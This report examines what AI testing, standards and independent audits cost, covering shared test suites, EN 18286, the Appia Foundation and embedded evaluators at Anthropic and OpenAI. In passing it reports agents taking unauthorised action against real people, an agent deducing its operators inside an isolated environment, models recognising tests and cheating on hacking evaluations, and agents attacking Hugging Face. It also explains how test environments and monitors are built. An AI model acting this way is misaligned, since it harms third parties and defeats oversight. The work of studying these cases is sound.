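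According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere run the project. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering about 22,000 models and 2,300 tests. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, rather than from firms submitting their own records. Papers often leave out details that a second user needs. In about 98% of cases, the service or software that ran the model is unknown.

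The database also has little on safety. None of its 25 most common tests is mainly about harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities. It has plenty of tests of writing and reasoning, but much less that would help a firm prepare a risk assessment.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the model. The estimate assumes 1,000 short questions per test, so reusing one result would save a firm between 2 cents and $1.60. Reusing a PaperBench result, by contrast, could save it $9,500.

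Hugging Face's article, which promotes Every Eval Ever, claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shortening tests combined. Its own figures don't support this for agent tests. Using a result twice halves the cost per user, but shortening the test already cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The claim is more plausible for tests like PaperBench, where there may be no good way to shorten the task. A shared result for a rented model also doesn't cover the instructions, data and filters that a downstream firm adds, so the firm can skip the general tests but still needs to test its finished product.

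### Reusing evidence that the environment is safe

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can be dangerous. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A firm that wants to run such tests must therefore build an environment the model can't escape from and show that it works. For a small firm or a country with a new testing body, building and checking that environment may cost more than the test.

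Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes that teams share the evidence about an environment along with the environment itself. Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, describes five features of a safe design:

- An outer barrier protects real systems even if the model breaks out of the inner test area.
- Several supervisors, human or AI, judge risky actions from different points of view.
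- An independent check uses evidence, such as a record of network traffic, to confirm that each control did its job.
- Monitoring sends its findings to the evaluators and never back to the model.
- A coordinated shutdown also stops any work that the model has passed to other agents or scheduled for later.

Suppose one team has shown that its environment blocks every connection to the internet. A second team uses the same environment but adds a tool for reading documents. Under Lu's proposal, the second team would rely on the first team's evidence that the network is blocked and spend its time checking whether the new tool opens a way out of the environment. Each later evaluation would cost less without becoming less safe.

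Nobody has yet worked out when old evidence still applies, and Lu leaves this to future research. A change of model could matter as much as a change of tools, since a more capable model may find a way out that earlier ones missed. Evidence about a rule that blocks all outside connections should stay valid for longer than evidence about an AI supervisor, because the rule doesn't depend on detecting what the model is planning. The supervisor has to recognise a harmful plan, and its record against last year's models is weak evidence of how it would do against this year's.

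### Leaked questions

Publishing a test lets firms share it at low cost, but it also makes it easier for models to learn the answers. Ghanem notes that people who enjoy capture-the-flag challenges post their solutions online. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a high score may show that a model has memorized solutions rather than that it has a dangerous skill. A published safety test can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that has learned to refuse the harmful requests in the test may still answer new ones.

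A test with newer questions can show how far to trust an old score. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, but 39.0% on a version that used security holes from the previous three months. Leaked answers might explain part of the gap, though the newer holes may simply be harder.

The two main remedies both reduce the saving. One is to keep the test secret, as MLCommons does with its official requests, and give developers a separate set for practice. This protects the test, but a firm can't study the exact requests that its chatbot failed. The other is to keep replacing the questions, which turns a one-time cost into a recurring one. If the 20 firms in the earlier example had to replace their €200,000 test completely every three months at the same price, each would pay €40,000 a year before running any tests.

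### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better or hide what it can do. Shared tests are easier to recognise because the same names, files and situations appear at every firm that uses them. In April 2026 the institute reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside one of its isolated environments. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows how many clues an ordinary test environment can contain, though it doesn't show that the agent would have behaved differently because of them.

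Firms can remove obvious clues that a model is being tested and vary the details from run to run. Petri does some of this automatically because its auditor model writes each conversation as it goes, and Anthropic added a check in 2026 for messages that look artificial. Lu's one-way monitoring also helps, because a model with no access to the monitor's findings can't learn what the evaluators are looking for. A firm whose product is already in use can build tests from real requests, with its customers' permission.

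Models can also cheat on a test by finding a shortcut that gives them a high score without having the skill. In July 2026 the institute said it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Someone therefore has to read what the model did. The institute also offers free tools for this, including Inspect Scout for analysing transcripts and Transect for following an agent's work. They save reading time, but the firm still needs a person who can recognise a shortcut.

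### Risks that a common suite misses

Shared tests cover risks that many firms have in common, such as a model answering requests for bomb-making instructions. The maker of CV-sorting software cares more about whether its product marks down applicants with foreign names or employment gaps. The software could pass every general test of harmful requests and still discriminate, because those tests don't measure how it sorts applicants.

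It makes sense for a firm to reuse the general tests and write a few specific ones. Inspect and Moonshot both allow this, so the firm doesn't have to write its own software to run and score the tests. It still needs examples of realistic applications and someone who knows what unfair treatment looks like in its market. Firms in the same industry could share that work if they trust each other with the data.

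### Who pays for upkeep

Shared tests can be faulty, and a faulty test gives wrong results to everyone who uses it. One version of a customer-service test let an agent pass 38% of the airline tasks by doing nothing. Batzner and colleagues repeated an older test with the same instructions but got different questions, because the order of some data rows had changed. Finding such faults takes skilled staff, who get little credit for it.

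Competing developers have a reason to contribute to shared tests. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. It lists risk evaluations among the things rivals could gain from sharing. It also warns that developers will find ways to game tests that aren't kept secure and up to date.

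For now, the upkeep of these tools depends on a few organisations. The British and Singaporean governments support Inspect and Moonshot, and MLCommons maintains AILuminate. Every Eval Ever relies on a small group of maintainers and on volunteers, who can become co-authors of its papers. Batzner and colleagues write that "no single entity has sufficient incentive to build it alone". The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused tests of new models so its team can work on making the results more reliable. A firm that had planned to use those results must now wait, pay for its own runs, or release its product without them.

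## Open standards and evidence that several firms can reuse

A shared test gives a firm a score, but the firm still has to decide whether the score is good enough and persuade its customers and regulators that it is. A standard is a set of requirements that a recognised body has agreed and published, and it can settle part of this in advance. Firms would save more if an assessment of one AI model also counted as evidence for every company that builds on it. A new industry group, the Appia Foundation, is trying to arrange this, though its detailed criteria don't seem to be public yet.

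### How a standard saves money

A small firm that has never had a quality management system won't know how many procedures the AI Act expects or how detailed its records must be. It may pay a lawyer and write too much out of caution, or write too little in a hurry and risk having to start again after an inspection. A standard turns the legal duty into a list of requirements, so the firm can see when it has done enough.

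A firm can also use one set of documents to answer several people. Suppose 12 customers each send the maker of CV-sorting software a safety questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer. The firm spends 240 hours, or €7,680 at the €32 hourly wage that the European Commission's study used. If all 12 accepted the same documents, the firm might need 60 hours to prepare them and 2 hours for each customer's remaining questions. That comes to 84 hours, or €2,688.

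In the EU, a standard can also have legal weight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, draft the ones for the AI Act at the Commission's request. The Commission then decides whether to publish a standard's reference in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. If it does, systems that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. This means authorities assume that such a system meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A firm may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance another way.

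For some products, harmonised standards can also let a firm avoid an outside check. The maker of a high-risk facial recognition system may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards for the relevant requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must examine the product, at an estimated cost of about €23,000 including paperwork, according to the Commission's study.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the European standards

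The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. A firm that follows it writes an AI policy, names the people responsible, assesses risks, keeps records and regularly checks whether its procedures work. An outside certifier can then issue a certificate, which the firm can show to customers in any country. The certificate covers how the firm manages its AI, not any particular product.

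The certificate does not give a firm a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that the ISO standard did not fully match the final law. One difference is that ISO management standards treat risk as anything that could affect the firm's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights.

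The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers its AI Risk Management Framework for free. Version 1.0, released in January 2023, groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Firms use it voluntarily, and NIST does not certify them. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) compares the framework with a separate set of AI controls. The controls met 47 of the framework's 72 items directly and the other 25 in part, so a firm that had adopted them for another reason would already directly meet about two thirds of the items. Saxton publishes the controls and judged the match, starting from a draft made with AI, so the count is only a rough guide.

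CEN and CENELEC adopted the first European standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It covers the quality management system that the Act requires, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that firms in any industry can use it. The standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Commission says other standards are still in development, including ones on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

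| Document | What it covers | Position in late 2026 | Price of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a firm manages its AI | Certificates available, no presumption of conformity | ISO charges for it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Advice on managing AI risks | Voluntary, no certificate | Free |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity since October | From €149.80 for the German draft |

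Firms that already follow the ISO standard can reuse much of their work. The British standards body BSI explains in *BS EN 18286:2026* that they can use a mapping between the Act's duties and their existing system. Firms with a different quality system can extend their own system instead.

EN 18286 covers what may be the most expensive duty for a small firm. The standard probably reduces what the firm spends on advice and on redoing work. It does little to reduce the salary cost of running the system, because an employee still has to follow the procedures.

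### The Appia Foundation

A firm can follow a standard and still not know how to prove it to a customer. On 17 June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation, which is meant to write the missing criteria for proving that a firm follows a standard.

Appia has 13 founding members. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply AI models, and Arm designs chips. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their products and services. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla AI insures AI systems.

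Appia's specifications will have two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" covers what a firm has to do, and "Assessment Enablement" covers how an assessor checks whether the firm has done it. For example, a requirement might be to manage risk for as long as a product is in use. The assessment layer could then list the records that would prove this and the gaps that would count as a failure.

Nemko Digital (2026), the AI arm of the testing company Nemko, expects the two layers to establish what exactly the assessor is examining, who is responsible for which part, and what counts as good enough to pass. The first of these is often hard to establish. For example, a recruitment product may contain a rented model, a filter from another company and the firm's own ranking code, and a certificate for "the AI" could refer to any of them.

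Each firm would use only the modules that match its role. In what Appia calls "evidence pass-through", a supplier demonstrates that its part meets the criteria, and its customers rely on that evidence instead of repeating the work. Nemko Digital itself uses recruitment as an example. For the maker of CV-sorting software, the process might look like this:

1. The model's supplier has an assessor check the model against the relevant modules and records which version the assessor examined.
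2. The software maker confirms that it uses the same version, in a way that the assessment covered.
3. It assesses the parts it controls, such as its instructions to the model, its ranking of applicants and the recruiter's ability to overrule the result.
4. It passes both sets of evidence to the employers who buy the product.

The software maker stays responsible for its own part and for how it uses the model. Meeting the criteria also doesn't make a product legal. The Appia Foundation calls conformity "a technical result, not a legal status", and leaves its legal effect to each country's law. An Appia assessment would therefore not give a product a presumption of conformity in the EU, although standards bodies could later adopt some of the specifications.

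The specifications will be free, but some will refer to standards from ISO and similar bodies, which a firm may have to buy before it can apply the specification in full.

Appia does not seem to have published any detailed specifications by early December. According to Nemko Digital, the plan was to release them with the full white paper in August 2026, then hold a webinar in September and a conference or round table in the autumn. On its website, the foundation invites companies to join while its members draft the text. It has left open whether it or others will run a certification scheme.

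### Twenty firms and one model

In an illustrative case, a full assessment of an AI product costs 100 units, and 60 of them go on the underlying model. Twenty downstream firms build on that model. If each buys a full assessment, they pay 2,000 units in total, and assessors examine the same model 20 times. With reuse, somebody pays the 60 units once. Each firm then pays 40 units to assess its own part and 5 units to check that the supplier's evidence fits its product:

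60 + 20 × (40 + 5) = 960

The total falls by 52%. Reuse is worthwhile with as few as two firms, which would pay 150 units between them instead of 200. A single firm would pay 105, slightly more than before.

| Twenty firms | Total | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 2,000 | 100 |
| Reuse, and the evidence fits every product | 960 | 48 |
| Five firms have to repeat the work on the model | 1,260 | 63 |
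| Checking the evidence costs 30 units instead of 5 | 1,460 | 73 |
| Only 20 of the 100 units concern the model | 1,720 | 86 |
| All twenty firms have to repeat the work on the model | 2,160 | 108 |

The saving depends heavily on how much of the assessment concerns the model. The 60 units may be about right for a chatbot that adds little to a rented model. For CV-sorting software, the main danger is that it ranks people unfairly, and the firm that makes the product has to do most of the work of assessing that. If only 20 units concern the model, reuse saves 14%.

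Expensive checks of the evidence can also use up much of the saving from reuse. If a supplier hands over only a one-page certificate, its customers have to ask what the assessor did. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what OpenAI thinks an outside evaluation should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the resources available and the methods for drawing out its abilities. With these details, a downstream firm could compare its own product with the assessed one within hours. Without them, the cost of checking could rise from 5 units towards 57, the point at which reuse stops saving 20 firms anything.

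The supplier could pay the 60 units itself, because a model that comes with usable evidence is easier to sell. Each customer would then pay 45 units, plus whatever the supplier adds to its prices. But the supplier would also choose the assessor, and customers might reasonably want to know how it made that choice.

### When the evidence no longer fits

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a firm's own data, produces a different model from the one the assessor examined. It can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data looks harmless. A firm that fine-tunes can still use the supplier's description of the original training data, but it has to retest how the model responds to harmful requests.

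A new use can invalidate evidence about a model even if the model hasn't changed. A supplier may have shown that its model gives safe answers to customers' questions about their orders, but that evidence is almost no help in judging whether the model treats job applicants fairly. The same problem arises when a firm connects a text-writing model to email or a payment system, because the model's mistakes can then send money to the wrong account instead of just producing a bad sentence.

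Testing parts separately can also miss problems that arise when they are combined. Suppose a supplier tested a filter on complete replies, but a firm that uses it shows each reply to the user piece by piece. Harmful text might reach the screen before the filter has seen enough of it to react, even though the model and the filter both passed their assessments. The firm would find this problem only by testing the finished product.

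Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, writes from an insurer's point of view that AI systems can change after release and behave differently from one use to another. That makes them harder to certify than the electrical goods that insurers began paying to have tested in the 1890s. For example, a supplier can replace a rented model overnight, whereas a toaster does not change after passing its test.

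Frequent updates make evidence useless sooner, but they also make sharing it more valuable. If the supplier in the example released four versions a year and each firm assessed its own part only once, the yearly total would be 5,600 units with 20 separate assessments of each version and 1,440 with reuse, a saving of 74%. In practice, firms would probably have to retest some of their own work after each update, which would reduce the saving.

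To notice such changes, a firm has to know what its product contains. Software companies already keep lists of the components in their programs so they can quickly check whether a newly discovered security hole affects them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) discusses doing the same for AI with an "AI bill of materials". From such a list, the CV firm could see that its supplier's evidence is for version 3 while its product now runs version 4, though the list wouldn't show whether a component is safe.

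*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the EU AI Act sets general duties to cooperate for any third party whose model, tool or service goes into a high-risk system. It adds that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines. A recruitment product might rely on a model that a second company has fine-tuned and a third rents out. If any of these companies can't or won't pass on the evidence, the firm at the end of the chain has to pay for the tests itself.

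### What missing standards cost

In November 2025, the European Commission estimated that a lack of standards would raise the cost of complying with the Act by 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year. That range is 34% of its 2021 estimate of €200 million to €600 million, including verification costs.

The percentage comes from the Commission's September 2025 survey of early adopters, which drew 44 responses. It can be rebuilt as a weighted average:

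0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 ≈ 34

In this calculation, 20% of respondents put the extra cost at around 80%, 13.33% put it at 65%, and 26.67% put it at 35%. The other 40% gave no figure, but the calculation counts them as zero, as if they had said that missing standards would add no cost. If those respondents are left out, the average is about 57%, and the yearly cost becomes €113 million to €340 million.

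Leaving them out isn't obviously right either. A company that gave no figure may not have known the extra cost, or may have expected none worth mentioning. The two averages are therefore better read as a range for this group of companies, from 34% if those that gave no figure expected no extra cost to 57% if they resembled the rest.

The group was also very small. The reported percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 answers but not 44, so some respondents probably skipped the question. If 15 companies answered, changing one company's answer from 80% to zero would lower the average from 34% to below 29%.

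The cost to firms in general could be higher or lower than the respondents estimated. Almost half of the respondents were large companies, and a small firm without a legal department might lose more than they do from having no standard to follow. But the respondents were telling the Commission how burdensome its law was, so they had a reason not to understate the burden, and their answers were guesses about rules that mostly didn't apply yet. It is reasonable to believe that missing standards raise costs noticeably, but the survey can't show whether they do so by a fifth or by a half.

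For a single system, the extra 34% is not large. On the Commission's estimate of €10,000, it adds €3,400, which would buy two to fourteen hours of the outside advice priced in the Commission's earlier study. The cost is also temporary. A firm that waits for the remaining standards may avoid most of it if CEN and CENELEC finish them well before December 2027, when the duties for recruitment software begin. Firms that started early pay the most, because they have to guess what the standards will require and correct their work afterwards.

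### Who writes the rules

Companies send many of the people who write standards, and some of those companies will have to follow those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that corporations are writing the rules for their own AI products behind closed doors. The group looked at 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a summary of the findings, 55% of them represented companies or consultancies, 23 came from universities, and 13 represented civil society.

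Some of this is hard to avoid, because the people who know how to test models mostly work for companies that build or test them. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, also contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A head count also doesn't show that companies weakened a particular requirement. Someone would have to compare the drafts and find out who asked for each change.

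That is difficult when the meetings are closed. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that there were no public minutes or list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the standards bodies' code of conduct, which includes transparency and binds every participant. This is a weak answer because a code of conduct doesn't let outsiders see who argued for what.

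The group then took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions do their work. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman still asked the Commission to get more openness from the bodies that draft the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

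Large companies could also distort a standard in the opposite direction, by making it so demanding that small rivals can't afford to follow it. A requirement for a separate compliance department would make little difference to Microsoft, but it could put a firm of a dozen people out of business. Public scrutiny helps prevent this too, if small firms have time to read the drafts.

Appia is open to the same objection. Its 13 founders are all companies and its members write the specifications, so Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could be assessed against criteria they helped write. The foundation plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but advisers don't normally have a vote. The members' differing interests may be a better safeguard. An insurer loses money if it relies on weak evidence, and Siemens or Mastercard would have to answer to their customers for a faulty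 model. But small downstream firms, which stand to save the most relative to their size, aren't among the founders.

### Delay, price and paperwork

The European Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023. They were due in August 2025, as Smith notes, but the first one did not arrive until July 2026. By then, firms had gone through much of their preparation time without knowing what the standards would contain. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, which calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". If that is right, the delay made it harder for firms to prepare efficiently.

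Committees need time to reach agreement, and a hurried standard could lock in bad practice for years. In the meantime, firms could work from other documents, such as the drafts and ISO/IEC 42001. But the delay added to compliance costs, and lawmakers gave it as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, so job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection those duties were meant to provide.

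Formal standards are slow to draft, so it makes sense to use them for lasting duties and leave the tests themselves to bodies that can replace them within months. A rule about who must approve a test before a product goes on sale will probably make as much sense in 2030 as it did in 2023, but a list of hacking tests from 2023 would have been useless by the time CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286.

Buying standards costs firms little compared with a quality system. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, which is less than the price of an hour of the cheapest legal advice in the Commission's study. Ten documents at that price would cost about €1,500. That is annoying for a small firm, but a quality system costs more than a hundred times as much.

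Paywalls do more harm to people who aren't buying the standard to sell a product. A rejected job applicant or a journalist would have to pay to find out what a company had to do to earn its presumption of conformity. In March 2024, the EU's highest court overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit groups access to harmonised standards, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). The ruling gives people an argument for requesting a standard, but they still can't look one up as they would a law.

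The most important objection for safety is that firms may follow a standard on paper and change nothing else. A maker of CV-sorting software could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, keep complete, signed records of its bias tests, and still sell a product that marks down applicants with foreign names. This is possible because the standard sets no limit on how differently a product may treat equally good applicants.

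Procedures are still useful. A firm that must record its test results will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about a problem, and an inspector can work through an orderly file much faster than a pile of emails. But Dawson points out, from the insurer's side, that a policy document doesn't show how a model performs or fails, and a benchmark score rarely shows how it behaves in daily use. An insurer needs evidence from the system in operation. If Appia's criteria require that kind of evidence, they could make it harder for firms to comply on paper alone. If they mostly require policies and signatures, twenty firms will be able to reuse the same paperwork, at less than half the price, without anyone having tested the model properly.

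## Independent audits and ways to pay for them

A firm's paperwork is more convincing when someone outside the firm has checked it against the real system. Most of the cost of an audit is the time skilled people spend inside one company, which firms can't share as easily as a test. Audits can still get cheaper if firms and auditors stop negotiating each one from scratch and if several readers accept the same report. Who pays also affects quality, because an auditor that depends on a firm's fees has a reason to go easy on that firm.

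### What happens in an audit

The firm and the auditor first agree on the scope, meaning the claims the auditor will check. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call for audits of frontier developers to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Real audits are much narrower. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, describes an audit that will examine only whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. A narrow scope saves money but leaves the other risks unchecked.

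Next, the firm has to give the auditor access. Its lawyers write a contract, its security staff set up accounts and computers, and its managers decide which documents, models and employees the auditor may see. The auditor has to protect what it learns. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers discuss unreleased models only by codename, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so it can't save much on security.

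An audit can involve reading a report, interviewing staff or attacking a system. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026, it read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also asked more than two dozen questions, which Anthropic's staff had to answer. Shared evaluation software lowers the cost of the tests but doesn't shorten the interviews.

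Before publication, the firm checks the auditor's report for mistakes and confidential details. Often only senior researchers can tell which details would help a competitor, and their time is expensive. The firm then has to fix any problems the auditor found, which may cost more than the audit.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen within days or weeks, and want every finding to list its assumptions and lapse when one no longer holds. A firm that wants a valid report all year therefore has to pay for some continuous checking as well.

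### What audits cost

Frontier developers and their auditors don't seem to publish prices for complete audits. They sometimes publish how many people worked on an audit and for how long, which allows a rough cost estimate using The Future Society's salary figure of about €24,000 per person per month.

| Audit in 2026 | Auditors' time | Rough salary cost |
|---|---|---|
| METR attacks part of Anthropic's internal monitoring | One person, three weeks | €17,000 |
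| METR and Redwood Research attack OpenAI's internal monitoring | Two people, three weeks | €33,000 |
| METR studies how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | €150,000 |
| Apollo Research studies OpenAI's models | Six people, four months | €580,000 |

METR gives the staff time for the first two, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives it for the third, which also involved about fifteen interviews. The last estimate assumes that all six people work full time. The estimates exclude computing, security, office costs and the developer's own staff time, so the full costs are higher, perhaps several times as high.

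In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the auditor METR sought around $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, one of which was assessing risk across the whole frontier industry. It has since raised much more, with about $71 million committed in six months.

The largest published sum is in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to build capacity for independent evaluation. This is an investment plan rather than the price of an audit. At the low end, the European Commission's study gives a fee of €18,200 for a product examination.

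Even the €580,000 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue only about 0.14% of that revenue. A developer of that size that refuses an audit is probably more worried about its secrets than about the fee.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits with the same name can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor has verified and how much it has accepted without checking.

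Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Level 2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and look more broadly at risks across the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

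At levels 3 and 4, the auditor assumes even less and looks at the full range of the company's systems, procedures and risks. A level 4 auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent that works inside the company. At level 1, an auditor might test the monitor on examples from the developer. At level 2, it might also interview engineers and search the monitoring records itself. But the auditor would have to show that no agent is missing from those records to rule out deception, which could mean accounting for all of the company's computing.

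Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and they call for research to make them affordable. One obstacle is that auditors need to check confidential information without leaking it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then have to verify that the summary is accurate and complete. Deep audits also need experts in security, evaluation and company governance, and developers want to hire many of the same people.

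The paper has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to look carefully at how much auditing it recommends. The levels are still useful because they make it harder to present a brief test as a full audit.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. This is relatively cheap, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that it misses important risks. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and it may recognise that it is being tested. The risks also depend heavily on the company's procedures, which evaluators can't test by questioning a model. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform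 for sharing AI models. The attack arose much earlier in development than the stage at which a final test would take place.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company while it trains and uses its models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. The team has six people, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

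| Evaluator | Agreed work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | No company veto, but Anthropic can redact sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine control, over four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
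| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error | Its own findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't block METR from publishing its conclusions. But in the study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

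OpenAI's evaluators have similar rights to explain what they had to leave out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

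The restriction on Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is harder to defend. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the lab will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. Outsiders have the least chance of learning about these models otherwise. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so somebody above the company's managers can act on them, but this doesn't inform the public.

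Both companies announced the idea in similar words. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access doesn't amount to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The six-week pilot is a reasonable start, but it gives evaluators less access than Altman promised.

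Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticises Anthropic's arrangement, pointing out that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR acknowledges. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. This seems a bigger problem than the social ties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

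### Making audits cheaper

Each developer currently has to judge whether an auditor is skilled and can keep secrets, and each customer or insurer that reads the report has to judge the auditor again. An accreditation body could do this once for everybody. Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates at several levels, with extra certificates for specialities. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of American listed companies.

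Accreditation might also raise prices. If the requirements are so strict that only a few firms can meet them, those firms can charge more. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so demand could grow faster than the supply of accredited auditors. Loose requirements would keep prices down, but a certificate would be weak evidence of an auditor's skill.

Standard contracts would save legal work. If five developers each hired four auditors, they would need 20 contracts. If each contract took 100 hours of legal work at €250 an hour, the total would be €500,000. A standard contract that needed only 20 hours of changes each time would cut this to €100,000. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to describe the terms of its pilot, and will also report which requests for access OpenAI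 refused. Reporting these details costs almost nothing and helps readers judge the result.

An auditor can also design its method once and use it at several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR still had to examine each company's models and procedures, but it could use one plan for all four.

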